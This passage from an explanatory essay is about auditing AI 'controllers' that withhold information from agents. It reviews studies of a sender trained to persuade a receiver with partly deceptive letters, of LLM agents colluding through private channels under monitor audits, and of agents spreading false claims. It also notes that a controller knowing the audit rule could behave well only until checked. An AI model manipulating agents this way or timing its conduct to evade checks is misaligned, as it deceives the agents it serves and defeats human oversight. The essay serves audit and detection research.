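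Ilami and Heydari drew the links at random after the first round instead of using a trained controller, and kept them fixed for the rest of the game. They tested seven different numbers of links, from 0 to 90, and ran each setting 12 times. Including further tests of the links' arrangement and timing, they ran 1,080 episodes.

| Game | What each agent chooses | Group score, no links | Group score, 90 links | Trend as links increase |
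|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A safe 10, or pay 8 to try an option that turns out to be worth 24 | 1,823 | 2,031 | Up |
| Sum guessing | A number, so that all ten add up to a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 | Up |
| Stag hunt | Hare for 12, or stag for 20 if all ten choose it | 2,082 | 2,408 | None clear |
| Public goods | How many of 20 tokens to put in a pool that is multiplied by five and shared | 9,299 | 5,514 | Down |
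| Threshold public goods | How many tokens to give toward a hidden total that unlocks a reward for all | 3,628 | 2,793 | Down |
| Crowded bar | Home for 1, or a bar that pays 10 with up to six visitors and −2 with more | 192 | 125 | Down |

The scores are sums over agents and rounds, with each round counting 5 percent less than the one before. In the first three games, what benefits an agent mostly benefits the group, and more links raised the group's score or made no clear difference. In the other three, agents can gain by free-riding or by crowding a shared resource, and more links lowered the group's score.

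The effect was large in the public goods game, where each token an agent contributes returns half a token to it and five to the group as a whole. Judging from the scores, agents contributed about 13 of their 20 tokens on average when they couldn't see one another, and fewer than 6 when they could see everyone. Ilami and Heydari conclude that the agents copied one another's low contributions. They stress that copying could in principle have spread generosity instead, so the rules of a game aren't enough to predict whether disclosure will increase or reduce cooperation.

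In the crowded bar, hiding moves prevented only a small part of the loss. With all 90 links, the group scored 125, slightly less than the 128 it would have earned if everyone had stayed home every night. Without links, it scored 192. Six visitors a night would have earned 821. A controller that could send private recommendations could reach that figure by choosing six agents at random each night. Those six would want to go, and each of the others would stay home, because a seventh visitor would turn a payoff of 10 into −2.

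Comparing only two levels of disclosure can mislead. In the threshold game, the group's score fell from 3,628 with no links to 3,057 with 40, recovered to 3,572 with 70, and dropped to 2,793 with 90. Someone who compared only no links with 70 would conclude that disclosure barely lowered the score. Ilami and Heydari suggest that links spread free-riding but also help agents coordinate a final effort to reach the threshold. Results varied widely between runs in the middle of the range, so the shape of this curve is uncertain.

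Even 90 links fall short of full disclosure, because they show every past move but never the target in sum guessing or the threshold in the threshold game, both of which the experimenters knew all along. If a platform published every participant's moves but withheld such a number, comparing few links with many would not reveal the most important thing it was hiding.

### The arrangement of links

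The arrangement of links can matter as well as their number. Ilami and Heydari compared four networks with 40 links each: one built around a few well-connected agents, one in which every agent had the same number of links, one that mixed the whole group well, and a "barbell" of two tight clusters joined by a bridge. The barbell did worst in all three games where more links had hurt. Its score was 30 percent below the best network's in the public goods game, 33 percent in the crowded bar and 13 percent in the threshold game. In the other three games, the arrangement made little or no reliable difference.

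Research on human cooperation would suggest the opposite, since tight clusters can protect cooperators from defectors. Ilami and Heydari attribute the result to agents in each cluster copying one another's harmful behaviour and seeing too little of the rest of the group to correct it. The barbell differs from the other networks in several ways, so the experiment can't show which feature was responsible.

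The barbell network's 40 links gave a public goods score of 6,189, while the best arrangement of 40 links gave 8,870. Seventy random links gave 6,204, about the same as the barbell. A controller that wanted low contributions could therefore keep disclosing the same number of records and change only who received them. An auditor who only counted messages would miss this, so the log would have to show who could see whom.

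The effect of timing was smaller, or at least less clear. In the crowded bar, the group did worse when most of the links came late in the game. Ilami and Heydari treat their timing results as exploratory because the differences between early and late disclosure weren't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

### Evidence of copying in the logs

The explanation for all these results assumes that agents respond to the moves they see. Ilami and Heydari tested this directly on about 26,000 logged decisions per game. For each decision, they measured how much the agent's move had changed since the previous round. They estimated how that change depended on the previous moves of the agents it could see, those it couldn't see, and the agent itself.

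In the public goods game, an agent raised its contribution by 0.38 tokens for each extra token that the agents it could see had contributed on average. Agents it couldn't see had almost no effect. The response to visible agents was positive in five of the six games and strongest in the stag hunt. It was slightly negative in the crowded bar, as expected in a game where agents do better by avoiding one another. The response to unseen agents in that game was even more negative, probably because the public summary showed everyone how full the bar had been.

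This test needs only a record of moves and of who could see whom, so someone could run it on a working system, but the results would be harder to interpret. Ilami and Heydari placed their links without regard to how the agents were behaving. A working system's controller might show each agent others who were already about to act the same way, which would look like copying in the results. The test also can't distinguish a cooperative controller from a manipulative one, because it measures only whether disclosure changed behaviour, and disclosure would do that under both.

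The pattern across the six games is only suggestive. Even if links had no real effect, the three aligned games would have a one in 20 chance of ranking above the other three. Ilami and Heydari also adjusted the payoffs in pilot runs until information could affect the results, and their bar prompt told agents that they "generally want to go". They used one small model and don't claim that others would behave the same way. Chen and colleagues' agents ran on a different model and also cooperated less when they saw partners' records, but both models date from 2024, and Heydari worked on both studies. Both studies report scores only for the group.

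### A sender trained on its own reward

Lin and colleagues trained a sender and a receiver, each to increase its own reward. In each round, the sender sees the full state and sends a message, and then the receiver, which sees only part of the state, acts. Both rewards depend on the state and the action. Because the sender can't act, it can raise its own reward only by changing what the receiver does.

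The method has two parts. The first, the signalling gradient, tells the sender how to adjust its information policy. Let π(m | s) be the probability that it sends message m in state s, let ρ(a | m) be the probability that the receiver then takes action a, and let W(s, a) be the sender's expected reward from that point on. Leaving out what the receiver sees for itself, the sender changes its parameters in the direction of the average value of

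W(s, a) × [∇ log π(m | s) + ∇ log ρ(a | m)],

where ∇ is the rate of change as the sender's parameters change. The first term in the brackets is standard in reinforcement learning, and makes messages more likely if good results followed them. The second traces the effect of a small change in the message on the receiver's choice. To calculate it, the sender needs access to the receiver's policy during training, though not afterwards. In plain terms, the sender practises on a copy of the receiver whose reactions it can measure exactly.

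The second part keeps the receiver listening. Lin and colleagues extend the obedience condition to messages that needn't recommend an action. Let d(s) be how often state s comes up and U(s, a) the receiver's expected reward. For every message m and every alternative m′,

Σₛ d(s) π(m | s) Σₐ [ρ(a | m) − ρ(a | m′)] U(s, a) ≥ 0.

When the receiver gets m, it must do at least as well on average by responding to m as by acting as though it had received m′. Training penalizes the sender whenever its policy breaks this rule.

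Their first test, Recommendation Letter, closely resembles the prosecutor's problem. A professor writes letters for students, a third of whom are strong, and earns 1 for each student an employer hires. The employer earns 1 for hiring a strong student, loses 1 for hiring a weak one, and gets 0 for not hiring. Lin and colleagues calculated the rewards for three possible outcomes and found that different training methods led to each one.

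| Training method | Outcome | Professor's reward per student | Employer's reward per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's own reward, without the constraints | The employer ignores the letters and hires nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Professor's own reward, with the constraints | Letters recommend every strong student and nearly half of the weak ones | Just under ⅔ | Just above 0 |
| Feedback from the employer only | Honest letters | ⅓ | ⅓ |

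The constraints therefore helped the professor a great deal but the employer hardly at all. Like the judge, the employer gained just enough to keep listening.

Adding up everyone's rewards hides this. The professor and employer together earn two thirds of a point per student whether the letters are honest or persuasive. Lin and colleagues plot this total to argue that a self-interested and somewhat deceptive sender need not harm social welfare. That is true of the total, but collective welfare, which leaves out the controller's own payoff, falls from a third of a point to almost nothing when the letters are persuasive. They also note that a sender could take the joint reward as its goal, but in this test that wouldn't make it honest, because the professor gains exactly as much from a weak hire as the employer loses. A company could truthfully say it had trained its controller to maximize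 total welfare, and the controller could still have written the persuasive letters.

A modest change to the constraints had a large effect on the professor's honesty. Lin and colleagues required the employer to gain by a margin from heeding the letters, rather than just not lose. They measured honesty as the difference between strong and weak students' chances of getting the same letter. It rose with the margin and with the penalty for breaking the constraints, eventually reaching a very high level. An auditor would want a record of both settings and the reward, since the same professor can exploit the employer or inform it depending on those settings.

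An outsider would have learned little from the messages alone. In some runs, the professor learned to send "1" for students it recommended, and in others "0". The employer could interpret the code either way. An auditor would have to compare the messages with the students' actual quality or the employer's decisions to work out what they meant.

In the second test, Reaching Goals, a receiver moves over many rounds around a small grid that holds a red apple and a green one. The sender earns a reward when the receiver reaches the red apple, and the receiver earns one when it reaches the green. The sender knows where both apples are, but in the main version the receiver sees only its own position. Lin and colleagues found that the signalling gradient was essential in this test, because each message affects where the receiver is when the next one arrives. The sender's reward fell when the receiver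 could see more for itself. They judge their method mainly by the sender's reward, so the test is better evidence that a sender can learn to steer a receiver than of how the receiver fares.

### Identical levers and known motives

Each of the three experiments changes what agents see but not their payoffs or available moves. Chen and colleagues' controller held back a neighbourhood's poor record, and the professor made strong and weak students harder to tell apart. Both withheld unfavourable facts, and the recipients acted as the controller wanted. Readers know that one controller served the agents and the other served itself only because each paper states its controller's reward.

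An outsider would find it hard to work out which reward a controller was trained on. A platform that took a 10 percent commission on every point its agents earned would train the same controller as Chen and colleagues did, because maximizing the total also maximizes a tenth of it. If another platform sold protection against cheats and profited when agents defected, its best choice among the fixed rules would be to show every agent its partner's full record. That rule cut cooperation to 11 percent, and the platform could advertise it as transparency.

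The agents' ability to learn also affects how much harm a selfish controller can do. The employer in Recommendation Letter learned from its own rewards and could stop reading the letters, so the professor couldn't keep its reward below the 0 it would earn by hiring nobody. Chen and colleagues' agents lacked this protection because their model's parameters never changed and the printed prompt didn't mention that anyone was choosing what they saw. A controller with its own agenda could keep exploiting agents like these in ways that would soon lead a learning agent to ignore it.

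None of the three studies ran the payment-switch test, in which an auditor changes only the controller's reward and compares the policies it chooses. Lin and colleagues came closest. Their professor became honest when it learned from the employer's feedback, but the training algorithm changed along with the reward. Chen and colleagues' system would suit the test well. Researchers could keep the agents and game the same, train one controller on the total score and another on the score of a few favoured agents, and record every agent's score. They could then tell the agents each policy and rerun the games to see whether the agents still go along with each one.

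## What audits of agent logs can detect

A message log shows what a controller sent, but to judge why it withheld something, an auditor needs a record of each decision with five parts. The table shows the five parts for one round of the prisoner's dilemma in which a controller hid most of agent A's history from agent B.

| Part of the record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| What the controller knew | A defected in 20 of its last 23 rounds |
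| What each agent received | B saw only A's last move, which was to cooperate |
| The reason the controller gave | Long records discourage cooperation |
| What each agent did | B cooperated and A defected |
| Who gained | A scored 5, B scored 0, and the controller earned a fee of 0.5 |

The first two entries together show what the controller withheld. The controller should log its reason before the round ends, so that it can't fit the reason to the result. The log must list each agent's payoff separately, including the controller's. An auditor also needs facts that change less often, such as the announced policy, the version of each model and the reward used to train the controller. Even a complete text log misses non-text communication, such as the internal numerical states that agents pass to one another in the experiments in *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026).

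### Measuring a coalition's advantage

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested teams of language-model agents that were supposed to pursue a shared goal. In one test, modelled on the Jira software for assigning work, each agent represented an engineer with particular skills. The agents discussed their plans, then each picked one task. The team earned points for completing tasks, especially urgent ones, and lost points for effort and duplicated work.

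To measure whether some agents did better at the others' expense, Nakamura and colleagues calculate each agent's regret. This is how much more the agent could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. If x is the full list of choices and rᵢ is agent i's reward, then

regretᵢ = max over xᵢ′ of rᵢ(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(x).

A coalition's advantage is the average regret of the agents outside it minus the average regret of its members. For example, if two members have regrets of 0 and 2, and the four other agents have regrets of 3, 4, 4 and 5, the averages are 1 and 4, so the advantage is 4 − 1 = 3.

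Nakamura and colleagues then ran the Jira test in 40 pairs. Both runs in a pair started from the same random seed, but only one was audited. They gave the coalition a private channel and told its members to maximize their joint reward. In the audited runs, another copy of the same model, GPT-5.4 Mini, read the private messages and reported any coordination it found on the public message board. The coalition's average advantage was 3.799 without the audit and 0.417 with it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction runs from 0.709 to 6.055, so the audit probably helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

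This result shows that auditing can deter or disrupt collusion. The coalition may have given up its plans, or the other agents may have read the reports and protected themselves. The result doesn't show that an audit can prove a controller's motive, because the experimenters assigned the motive.

The experiment also gives no false-alarm rate, because every coalition in it had instructions to collude. The monitor's prompt told it to flag agents that privately agreed on who would take which task, whether or not they discussed the effect on anyone else. Two honest agents who used a private channel to avoid duplicating work could meet that description. In another test, two agents with no instructions to collude exchanged messages of this kind.

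### Suspicious messages and actual gains

Messages can look collusive without producing any benefit. In tests of 19 language models, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel but no instruction to collude. An automated judge rated the messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. The average rating rose by 0.51, with a 95 percent interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The pair's average advantage rose by 0.31, with an interval from −0.52 to 1.19, which is consistent with no effect. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, but about half would show a rise by chance.

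Agents can also gain an advantage without causing obvious damage. In a hospital test, one agent distributed supplies among departments, much like a controller. Coalitions that included this agent and tried to stay hidden usually gained an advantage, but the whole system performed about as well as an honest team, so an auditor who looked only at total performance would have missed them.

Messages are harder to judge for manipulation than for collusion. Three people and the automated judge rated the same 36 transcripts. The human raters agreed fairly well on whether collusion had occurred, with a reliability score of 0.756, where 1 means perfect agreement. Their score was only 0.513 on whether agents had tried or planned to persuade, deceive or manipulate others. The judge agreed with the human consensus about as well as a single human rater did, with no significant difference, but that consensus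 was weak on manipulation, the question most relevant to detecting a manipulative controller.

Measuring advantage through regret avoids these problems of interpretation but creates others. In the two-road example, a traveller sent to the slow road on a good day could save 0.5 by switching if no one else did, while a traveller on the fast road could save nothing. If an auditor treated the travellers on the fast road as a coalition, that coalition would have an advantage of 0.5 that day, even under the fair policy. With random assignment, any fixed group's average advantage would approach zero over many days, but a group of favoured clients would keep its advantage. Nakamura and colleagues assume that the auditor already knows who belongs to the coalition, so they do not have to find such a group.

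An independent record of the facts can keep agents from accepting false claims even when nobody identifies who made them. In a meeting-scheduling test, some agents falsely claimed that a colleague was unavailable, and other agents accepted the claim in 8 of 40 cases. When Nakamura and colleagues gave every agent a record of the colleague's real availability that nobody could alter, no agent accepted the claim, although the agents sent about as many false claims as before. The same kind of record could supply the first entry in an audit without relying on the controller's word.

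### Inferring what an agent learned

An auditor who has only the delivered messages must work out what each recipient learned from them. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how well an automated judge can do this. Its agents act as personal assistants that arrange meetings without seeing one another's calendars. Each game has five agents, 16 time slots and five meetings. An agent may have to move an existing appointment, which inconveniences the person it represents.

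Zou and colleagues measure privacy loss mainly by having every agent report, after each round, how its beliefs about the others' calendars have changed, on a scale from −3 to 3 for each slot. They count a change as a leak only if it moves toward the truth. As a check, they gave another model only the messages a recipient had seen in that round and asked it to estimate the same changes.

The two methods agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.353, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Out of 24,727 beliefs about particular slots, the judge reported a change in 6,828 and the agents reported one in 7,914. Both reported a change in 4,472, or 43.5 percent of the beliefs that either method marked as changed. In those cases, they agreed on the direction of the change 64.3 percent of the time.

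The judge also found about 2.6 times as much leakage as the agents reported. Neither method measures the agents' beliefs directly, so this gap doesn't mean the agents were hiding something. An agent may overlook what a message implies, and a judge may flag an implication that had no effect on the agent. About 59 percent of the changes the judge reported pointed toward the truth, compared with 53 percent of those the agents reported. A judge's reading of a log is therefore a reasonable way to find messages worth checking, but weak evidence of what any one agent believed.

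These tests measured what messages revealed, which is easier to assess than what they omitted. A judge that reads only delivered messages may detect that B received little about A, but it can't determine whether the controller had any more information.

### Choosing which decisions to check

Large systems can produce more messages than an auditor can read. In *BRA-Audit*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) decide where to place a limited number of checks. They weight each output by the number of rounds since an auditor last checked the agent that produced it, multiplied by the number of outputs it can affect, including itself. They then choose the check that would remove the most unchecked weight from later work, recalculate, and repeat until they have used all the checks.

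For example, suppose three agents pass a result along a chain and an auditor checked all of them one round ago. Their outputs have weights of 3, 2 and 1. Checking the first agent removes a weight of 3 from two later outputs, for a benefit of 6. Checking the second removes 3 + 2 from one later output, for a benefit of 5, so the auditor starts with the first agent. If nobody had checked the second agent for four rounds, its weight would be 8 and the benefit of checking it would be 3 + 8 = 11, so the auditor would start with it instead.

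Wang and colleagues instructed a fifth of the agents in each system to spread false claims and corrupted results. On 150 reasoning questions, accuracy was 92 percent without the attack and 39 percent with it. Checking 40 percent of the possible points raised accuracy to 86 percent with their method of placing the checks and 82 percent with random placement, so random checks achieved about nine tenths of the improvement. On a task of generating research ideas, their method scored 0.902 out of 1 and random placement scored 0.821.

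The auditor also raised more false alarms when it checked more points. In runs without an attack, it raised none when it checked 20 percent of the points. At 40 percent, it raised a false alarm in 4.67 percent of the reasoning runs and 6 percent of the research runs. When it checked every point, these rates rose to 12 and 16 percent.

A controller that every message passes through would receive many checks under this rule, since its outputs affect so many others. But a controller that knew the rule could predict the next check and behave well until it was over. An auditor could reduce this risk by running some checks at random. The attacks also corrupted the content of the agents' work, which the auditor could examine. To check a controller that omits facts, the auditor needs a record of those facts.

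### The replay test

An auditor can run the replay test described earlier in six steps:

1. Choose the decisions at random or by a rule set in advance, so that nobody can select only those that support a conclusion.
2. Load the saved state of the whole system from just before the controller sent its messages.
3. Rerun the decision several times without changing anything, to see how much the results vary by chance.
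4. Give the withheld information to one agent and rerun the decision several times.
5. Give it to every agent that would have had it under full disclosure and do the same.
6. Let the agents continue to the end of the run each time, then compare the payoffs of each agent, the group and the controller.

A language model may answer the same prompt differently, so without the unchanged reruns an auditor could mistake ordinary variation for harm. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) used replays to test how the wording of speeches affects agents in games where players try to identify hidden opponents. The model's responses varied even at the setting meant to minimize randomness, so the researchers ran two unchanged replays for each comparison. They also reused the model's saved responses up to the first altered speech so that earlier chance differences could not affect the result.

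Another way to reduce this noise is to save the random numbers the model used to choose each word. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) reruns an agent with an edited prompt and the same random numbers, so chance in the model can't explain a difference in output. This requires a log that includes the random numbers as well as the text.

Restoring withheld information in a rerun adds text, which may affect the agent regardless of its content. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) addresses a similar problem in replays of games between AI agents by comparing a partner's real message with no message and with a fixed dummy message in the same format. An auditor could likewise add a dummy record in some reruns.

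Wording the restored message is also difficult, because the controller never wrote it. Chen and colleagues' agents reacted differently to cooperation rates written as numbers than to rates written as words, so an auditor should try more than one wording.

Rerunning only part of an interaction can hide the main effect. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's earlier replies but keeps the user's later messages the same, which isolates the effect of that reply on the model. In a game, fixing the later messages would prevent A from reacting to a change in B's behaviour. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes a more suitable method, C3, which keeps the history before a decision fixed, tries different messages or actions for one agent and measures their later effects on a cooperative team.

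When a controller has withheld several facts, restoring them one at a time may also mislead. If B would change its decision only after seeing two of them, restoring either one alone would show no effect. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which looks for the step that caused an agent to fail, handles such interactions with Shapley values. These are a standard way to divide a joint effect among its causes, by averaging what each cause adds over the different orders in which the causes could be added.

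Each replay can take seconds to minutes, according to *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026). The paper describes a small program trained to predict from a log which events would have the largest effects if replayed. An auditor could use such a ranking to choose cases to replay, along with some random ones, as long as the log includes what the controller withheld.

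### Why one round can mislead

In the example record, B would have defected if it had seen A's history. As in the earlier example with the same payoffs, hiding the history lowered B's payoff by 1 point and raised A's by 4, so the group gained 3. On this evidence, the controller sacrificed B's payoff to increase A's or the group's total.

The outcome over ten rounds depends on how the agents react. Suppose that if B had seen the history, both agents would have defected in every round and scored 10 each. The table shows three possible runs in which the controller hides the history and the first round is the same.

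| After the first round | B's score | A's score | Effect on B | Effect on the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A starts cooperating, and B continues to | 27 | 32 | +17 | +39 |
| A keeps defecting, and B starts to | 9 | 14 | −1 | +3 |
| A keeps defecting, and B keeps cooperating | 0 | 50 | −10 | +30 |

In the first case, B loses a point at the start but gains much more from the cooperation that follows. In the last, A exploits B in every round. The group's total rises in all three cases and the first-round replay always gives the same result, so an auditor can't use either to tell whether withholding information benefited B.

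A one-round replay of the prisoner's dilemma is biased against withholding information. Defecting always scores more in a single round, so if restoring the hidden history makes B defect, the replay will show that hiding it lowered B's score, even if the controller was only trying to build cooperation that would benefit both agents.

One full run isn't enough either, because B may meet different kinds of partners. Suppose half of them respond to cooperation, as in the first row, and half exploit B throughout, as in the last. Hiding their histories then gains B an average of 3.5 points per run, but each run gives either +17 or −10. An auditor would need about 60 runs for the average to be two standard errors above zero. If fewer than 37 percent of partners responded to cooperation, hiding their histories would harm B on average.

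### False alarms and misses

Each of the main signals can make an honest controller look guilty or a manipulative one look innocent.

| Signal of manipulation | How it can cause a false alarm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A weak or missing reason | An honest controller explains itself badly | A convincing cover story |
| Uneven treatment | Random assignment favours someone for a while, or agents need different information | A policy that harms everyone equally |
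| Losses in a replay | The auditor replays one round, restores the information to one agent or mistakes chance for an effect | Facts missing from the log, or a better policy than full disclosure |
| A policy that changes with the controller's payoff | A retrained controller differs in other ways | A controller that recognizes the test |

A controller's stated reason for hiding records is most useful as a prediction that can be tested. If the controller says it hides records to sustain cooperation, restoring them for everyone should reduce cooperation over a run. If restoring them makes no difference, the reason is wrong, though the controller may have believed it. If cooperation falls, the reason may be true but incomplete, because a controller that takes a share of every point earned has its own motive to sustain cooperation.

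The scheduling experiments of Zou and colleagues show that withholding information can produce uneven results with no sign of a selfish aim. When appointments differed in how costly they were to move, GPT-5.4 Mini mentioned its own costs or constraints in 6.3 percent of the messages checked, compared with 29.2 percent for other models. It also had the worst fairness score, because its excess costs were often far from the group's average. But it hadn't gained by staying quiet, since its users bore the highest excess costs of any model's users. The prompt had told all the agents not to share their cost functions, and this model may have followed that instruction more strictly. The silence and unequal costs alone might have led an auditor to suspect manipulation, but a record of who gained would have given a reason to doubt it.

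Equal treatment can be just as misleading. In the two-road example, the company that earned fees from the slower road gave no information to any traveller, so no traveller did worse than another. A replay that gave everyone the information would also show no loss, because full disclosure left the travellers no better off than silence. To detect this failure, an auditor has to compare the controller's policy both with full disclosure and with better alternatives, such as the private recommendations.

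An auditor who can run the payment-switch test described earlier could expose that company. Only one of the four signals, a response to a changed payoff, is direct evidence of whose payoff the controller pursues.

### Combining the evidence

These methods could form a single procedure, though no study appears to have validated it as a whole. Researchers tested the parts on different systems, mostly to find collusion, privacy leaks or the causes of failures. The order below combines their work with the theory of disclosure.

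An auditor would first check the controller's record of the facts against an independent source, then test whether its messages followed the announced policy. The auditor would next compare payoffs between groups chosen in advance, replay a random sample of decisions to the end of each run and, where possible, vary the controller's payoff and the agents' payoffs separately. The case for cooperation is strongest if the agents do worse when everyone receives the missing information, the stated reason predicts that loss, and the policy changes with the agents' payoffs but not with the controller's. Manipulation is more likely if the agents do better with the information and the policy changes with the controller's payoff. In the many cases that would fall between these patterns, the auditor should leave the motive undecided.

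How the auditor combines the signals affects the error rates. Suppose there are four independent signals, each of which catches 70 percent of manipulative controllers and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest ones. Flagging a controller when at least one signal is positive would flag 34 percent of honest controllers. Requiring all four to be positive would flag almost no honest controllers but would catch only 24 percent of manipulative ones. Real signals are unlikely to be independent, because an error in the record of what the controller knew would affect several of them.

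When manipulation is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose 10 runs in 1,000 involve manipulation and an auditor catches 9 of them. At the 4.67 percent false-alarm rate that Wang and colleagues found for reasoning tasks, the auditor would also flag about 46 of the 990 honest runs, so only about one flag in six would be correct. A flag would therefore be enough reason to replay a run or examine it more closely, but not to accuse an agent of manipulation.

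Researchers could test the whole procedure by training some controllers to serve the agents and others to serve themselves, then giving auditors the unlabeled logs and counting their mistakes. The test should include pairs of controllers that withhold the same amount, so that the auditors couldn't succeed just by counting missing messages.

### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires some logging, but not most of this record. High-risk AI systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to systems with high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk under Annex I, which covers AI in products that EU safety laws already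 regulate.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-keeping* page states that the logs must allow the recording of events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and monitoring its operation. The article leaves most providers to decide which events those are, and gives a specific list only for certain biometric identification systems. According to a summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that list includes when someone used the system, which database it searched, what data matched and who verified the result.

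None of these provisions expressly requires a provider to record what information a controller had but withheld, why it withheld it or who benefited. A regulator might argue that some of this is relevant to identifying risks, but the text is unclear on this point. The duty also doesn't apply to a controller that isn't part of a high-risk system, however much it restricts the information other agents receive.

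*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that where people and AI systems work together, logs of a high-risk system's inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors are not enough to fulfil the law's purpose. It argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible for what, or from poor delegation and oversight, which such logs don't capture. This reading of the law is the paper's own, not a court's. To make replay tests possible, a provider would also have to save the withheld facts and the state of the system.

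## Deployed platforms: evidence from outside data and official investigations

Platform companies rarely give outsiders the full records that an audit would need. Researchers usually work from data that users can obtain themselves, while regulators can demand internal documents. Ride-hailing and share trading offer one well-documented case of each kind. In both cases, hiding some information could benefit the platform's users, but the platform also hid information that this benefit doesn't justify hiding.

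### Why a ride-hailing platform might hide destinations

Romanyuk and Smolin (2019), in *Cream Skimming and Information Design in Matching Markets*, show how hiding job details from sellers can help both sellers and customers. In their model, customers arrive at a steady rate, and each contacts one free seller at random. A seller who accepts is busy for a fixed time, τ. A rejected customer leaves the platform. Together, the sellers have enough time to serve everyone.

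A seller who can see what each job is worth will turn down some profitable ones. If V is the most a seller can expect to earn per hour, accepting a job that takes τ hours means giving up τV in other work, so the seller takes only jobs worth at least τV. Economists call this cream skimming. Each rejection hurts the customer, and it also hurts other sellers because the seller who refused stays free to compete with them for better jobs.

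Suppose 100 drivers receive 80 requests an hour and every trip takes an hour. After costs, half the trips earn the driver £10 and the other half earn £2. If drivers can see the destinations, they accept only the £10 trips. They complete 40 trips an hour and earn an average of £4 an hour each. No driver wants a £2 trip, because it would take up an hour in which they could expect to earn £4. If the platform hides the destinations, drivers accept every request, because the average trip earns £6. They then complete 80 trips an hour and earn an average of £4.80 an hour each, and every passenger gets a ride.

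As in the example of the two roads, a replay test would mislead if it restored the information to only one driver. With 80 drivers busy at any time, the 20 free ones share 80 requests an hour, or four each. A driver who alone could see the destinations would wait half an hour on average for a £10 trip and earn £6.67 an hour, compared with £4 if every driver could see them.

The same policy can also harm drivers. If the poor trips lose £2 each instead of earning £2, hiding destinations lowers average earnings from £4 to £3.20. Drivers still accept every request, because the average trip earns £4, and a platform that takes a commission on each ride still gets twice as many rides. The message logs would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an auditor would need to know what each kind of trip earns after fuel and other costs, which the platform may not know.

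Even a platform that serves its users can often do better by disclosing some information than by hiding everything. If all sellers value jobs in the same way, two messages that amount to "accept" and "reject" are enough to achieve the best result. Sellers who differ are harder to guide. In Romanyuk and Smolin's example, professionals can profit from hard tasks, but amateurs can't. If the platform stops distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones, the professionals start accepting hard tasks, but the amateurs start refusing easy ones, so full disclosure is best when there are enough amateurs. In many other cases, the best policy groups the most attractive jobs with middling ones and describes the unattractive jobs accurately. A ride-hailing platform could do this by flagging trips to remote places, so that only drivers willing to make them would accept.

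In the 2018 working-paper version, Romanyuk and Smolin report that Uber didn't show drivers the destination until they had picked up the passenger, although drivers could ask twice a day for trips in a direction they chose. Uber's practice may have changed since, and it may vary by location. Uber had more reason to hide destinations when it charged fixed rates per mile and minute, because a platform that sets pay trip by trip can offer drivers more for unpopular trips.

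### What drivers' own data showed

In February 2023, Uber began setting prices trip by trip in London under a system it calls dynamic pricing. Drivers' accounts suggest the system covered the whole UK by that summer. Before the change, Uber kept a fixed share of each fare, first 20 percent and later 25 percent. Now it calculates the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately, partly from factors it doesn't disclose. It also removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly statements and barred drivers from asking passengers what they had paid.

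Cream skimming doesn't explain why Uber would hide the rider's fare from the driver. A driver who knows her own pay, the distance and the destination already knows what a trip is worth to her. Seeing the fare would make her pickier only if she refused trips on which she thought Uber was keeping too much. But hiding the fare does prevent her from seeing how much Uber keeps.

Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, obtained the missing fares through data protection law, which entitles people in the UK and the EU to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers and files data requests for them. The sample covered 258 UK drivers and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

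Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver. The files didn't include a trip number for each payment, so the researchers matched payments to trips by time. They also met with 15 drivers to decide what to measure, and checked with drivers that the fare field held what passengers had paid.

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for requests | £22.20 | £19.06 |
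| Hourly pay, not counting that time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Fare revenue left for Uber per hour of driving, after the driver's pay | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after and adjust for inflation, but they don't deduct drivers' costs. The last row compares January 2020 to February 2022 with March 2023 to October 2024. Binns and colleagues don't say they adjusted this comparison for inflation, which was high in Britain between those periods, so the real increase may be smaller than the 38 percent they report.

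Most of the fall in hourly pay came from drivers spending more of their time waiting. Pay fell by 14 percent if waiting time counts as work, but only 3 percent if it doesn't. The two measures imply that drivers spent roughly 60 percent of their time on paid work before the change and 53 percent after it. More drivers on the road could explain the extra waiting without any change in what Uber told them, and drivers at the researchers' workshop did complain that there were more drivers.

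The evidence on Uber's share is more directly relevant to the hidden fare. Its mean share stayed at 25 percent, but the share now varies widely, with Uber keeping more than half of some fares and losing money on other trips. Uber also tends to take a larger share of higher fares, so its share averaged across trips can stay the same while it keeps more of the total that passengers pay. For example, if it keeps 10 percent of a £10 fare and 40 percent of a £40 fare, its average share is 25 percent, but it keeps £17 of the £50 total, or 34 percent.

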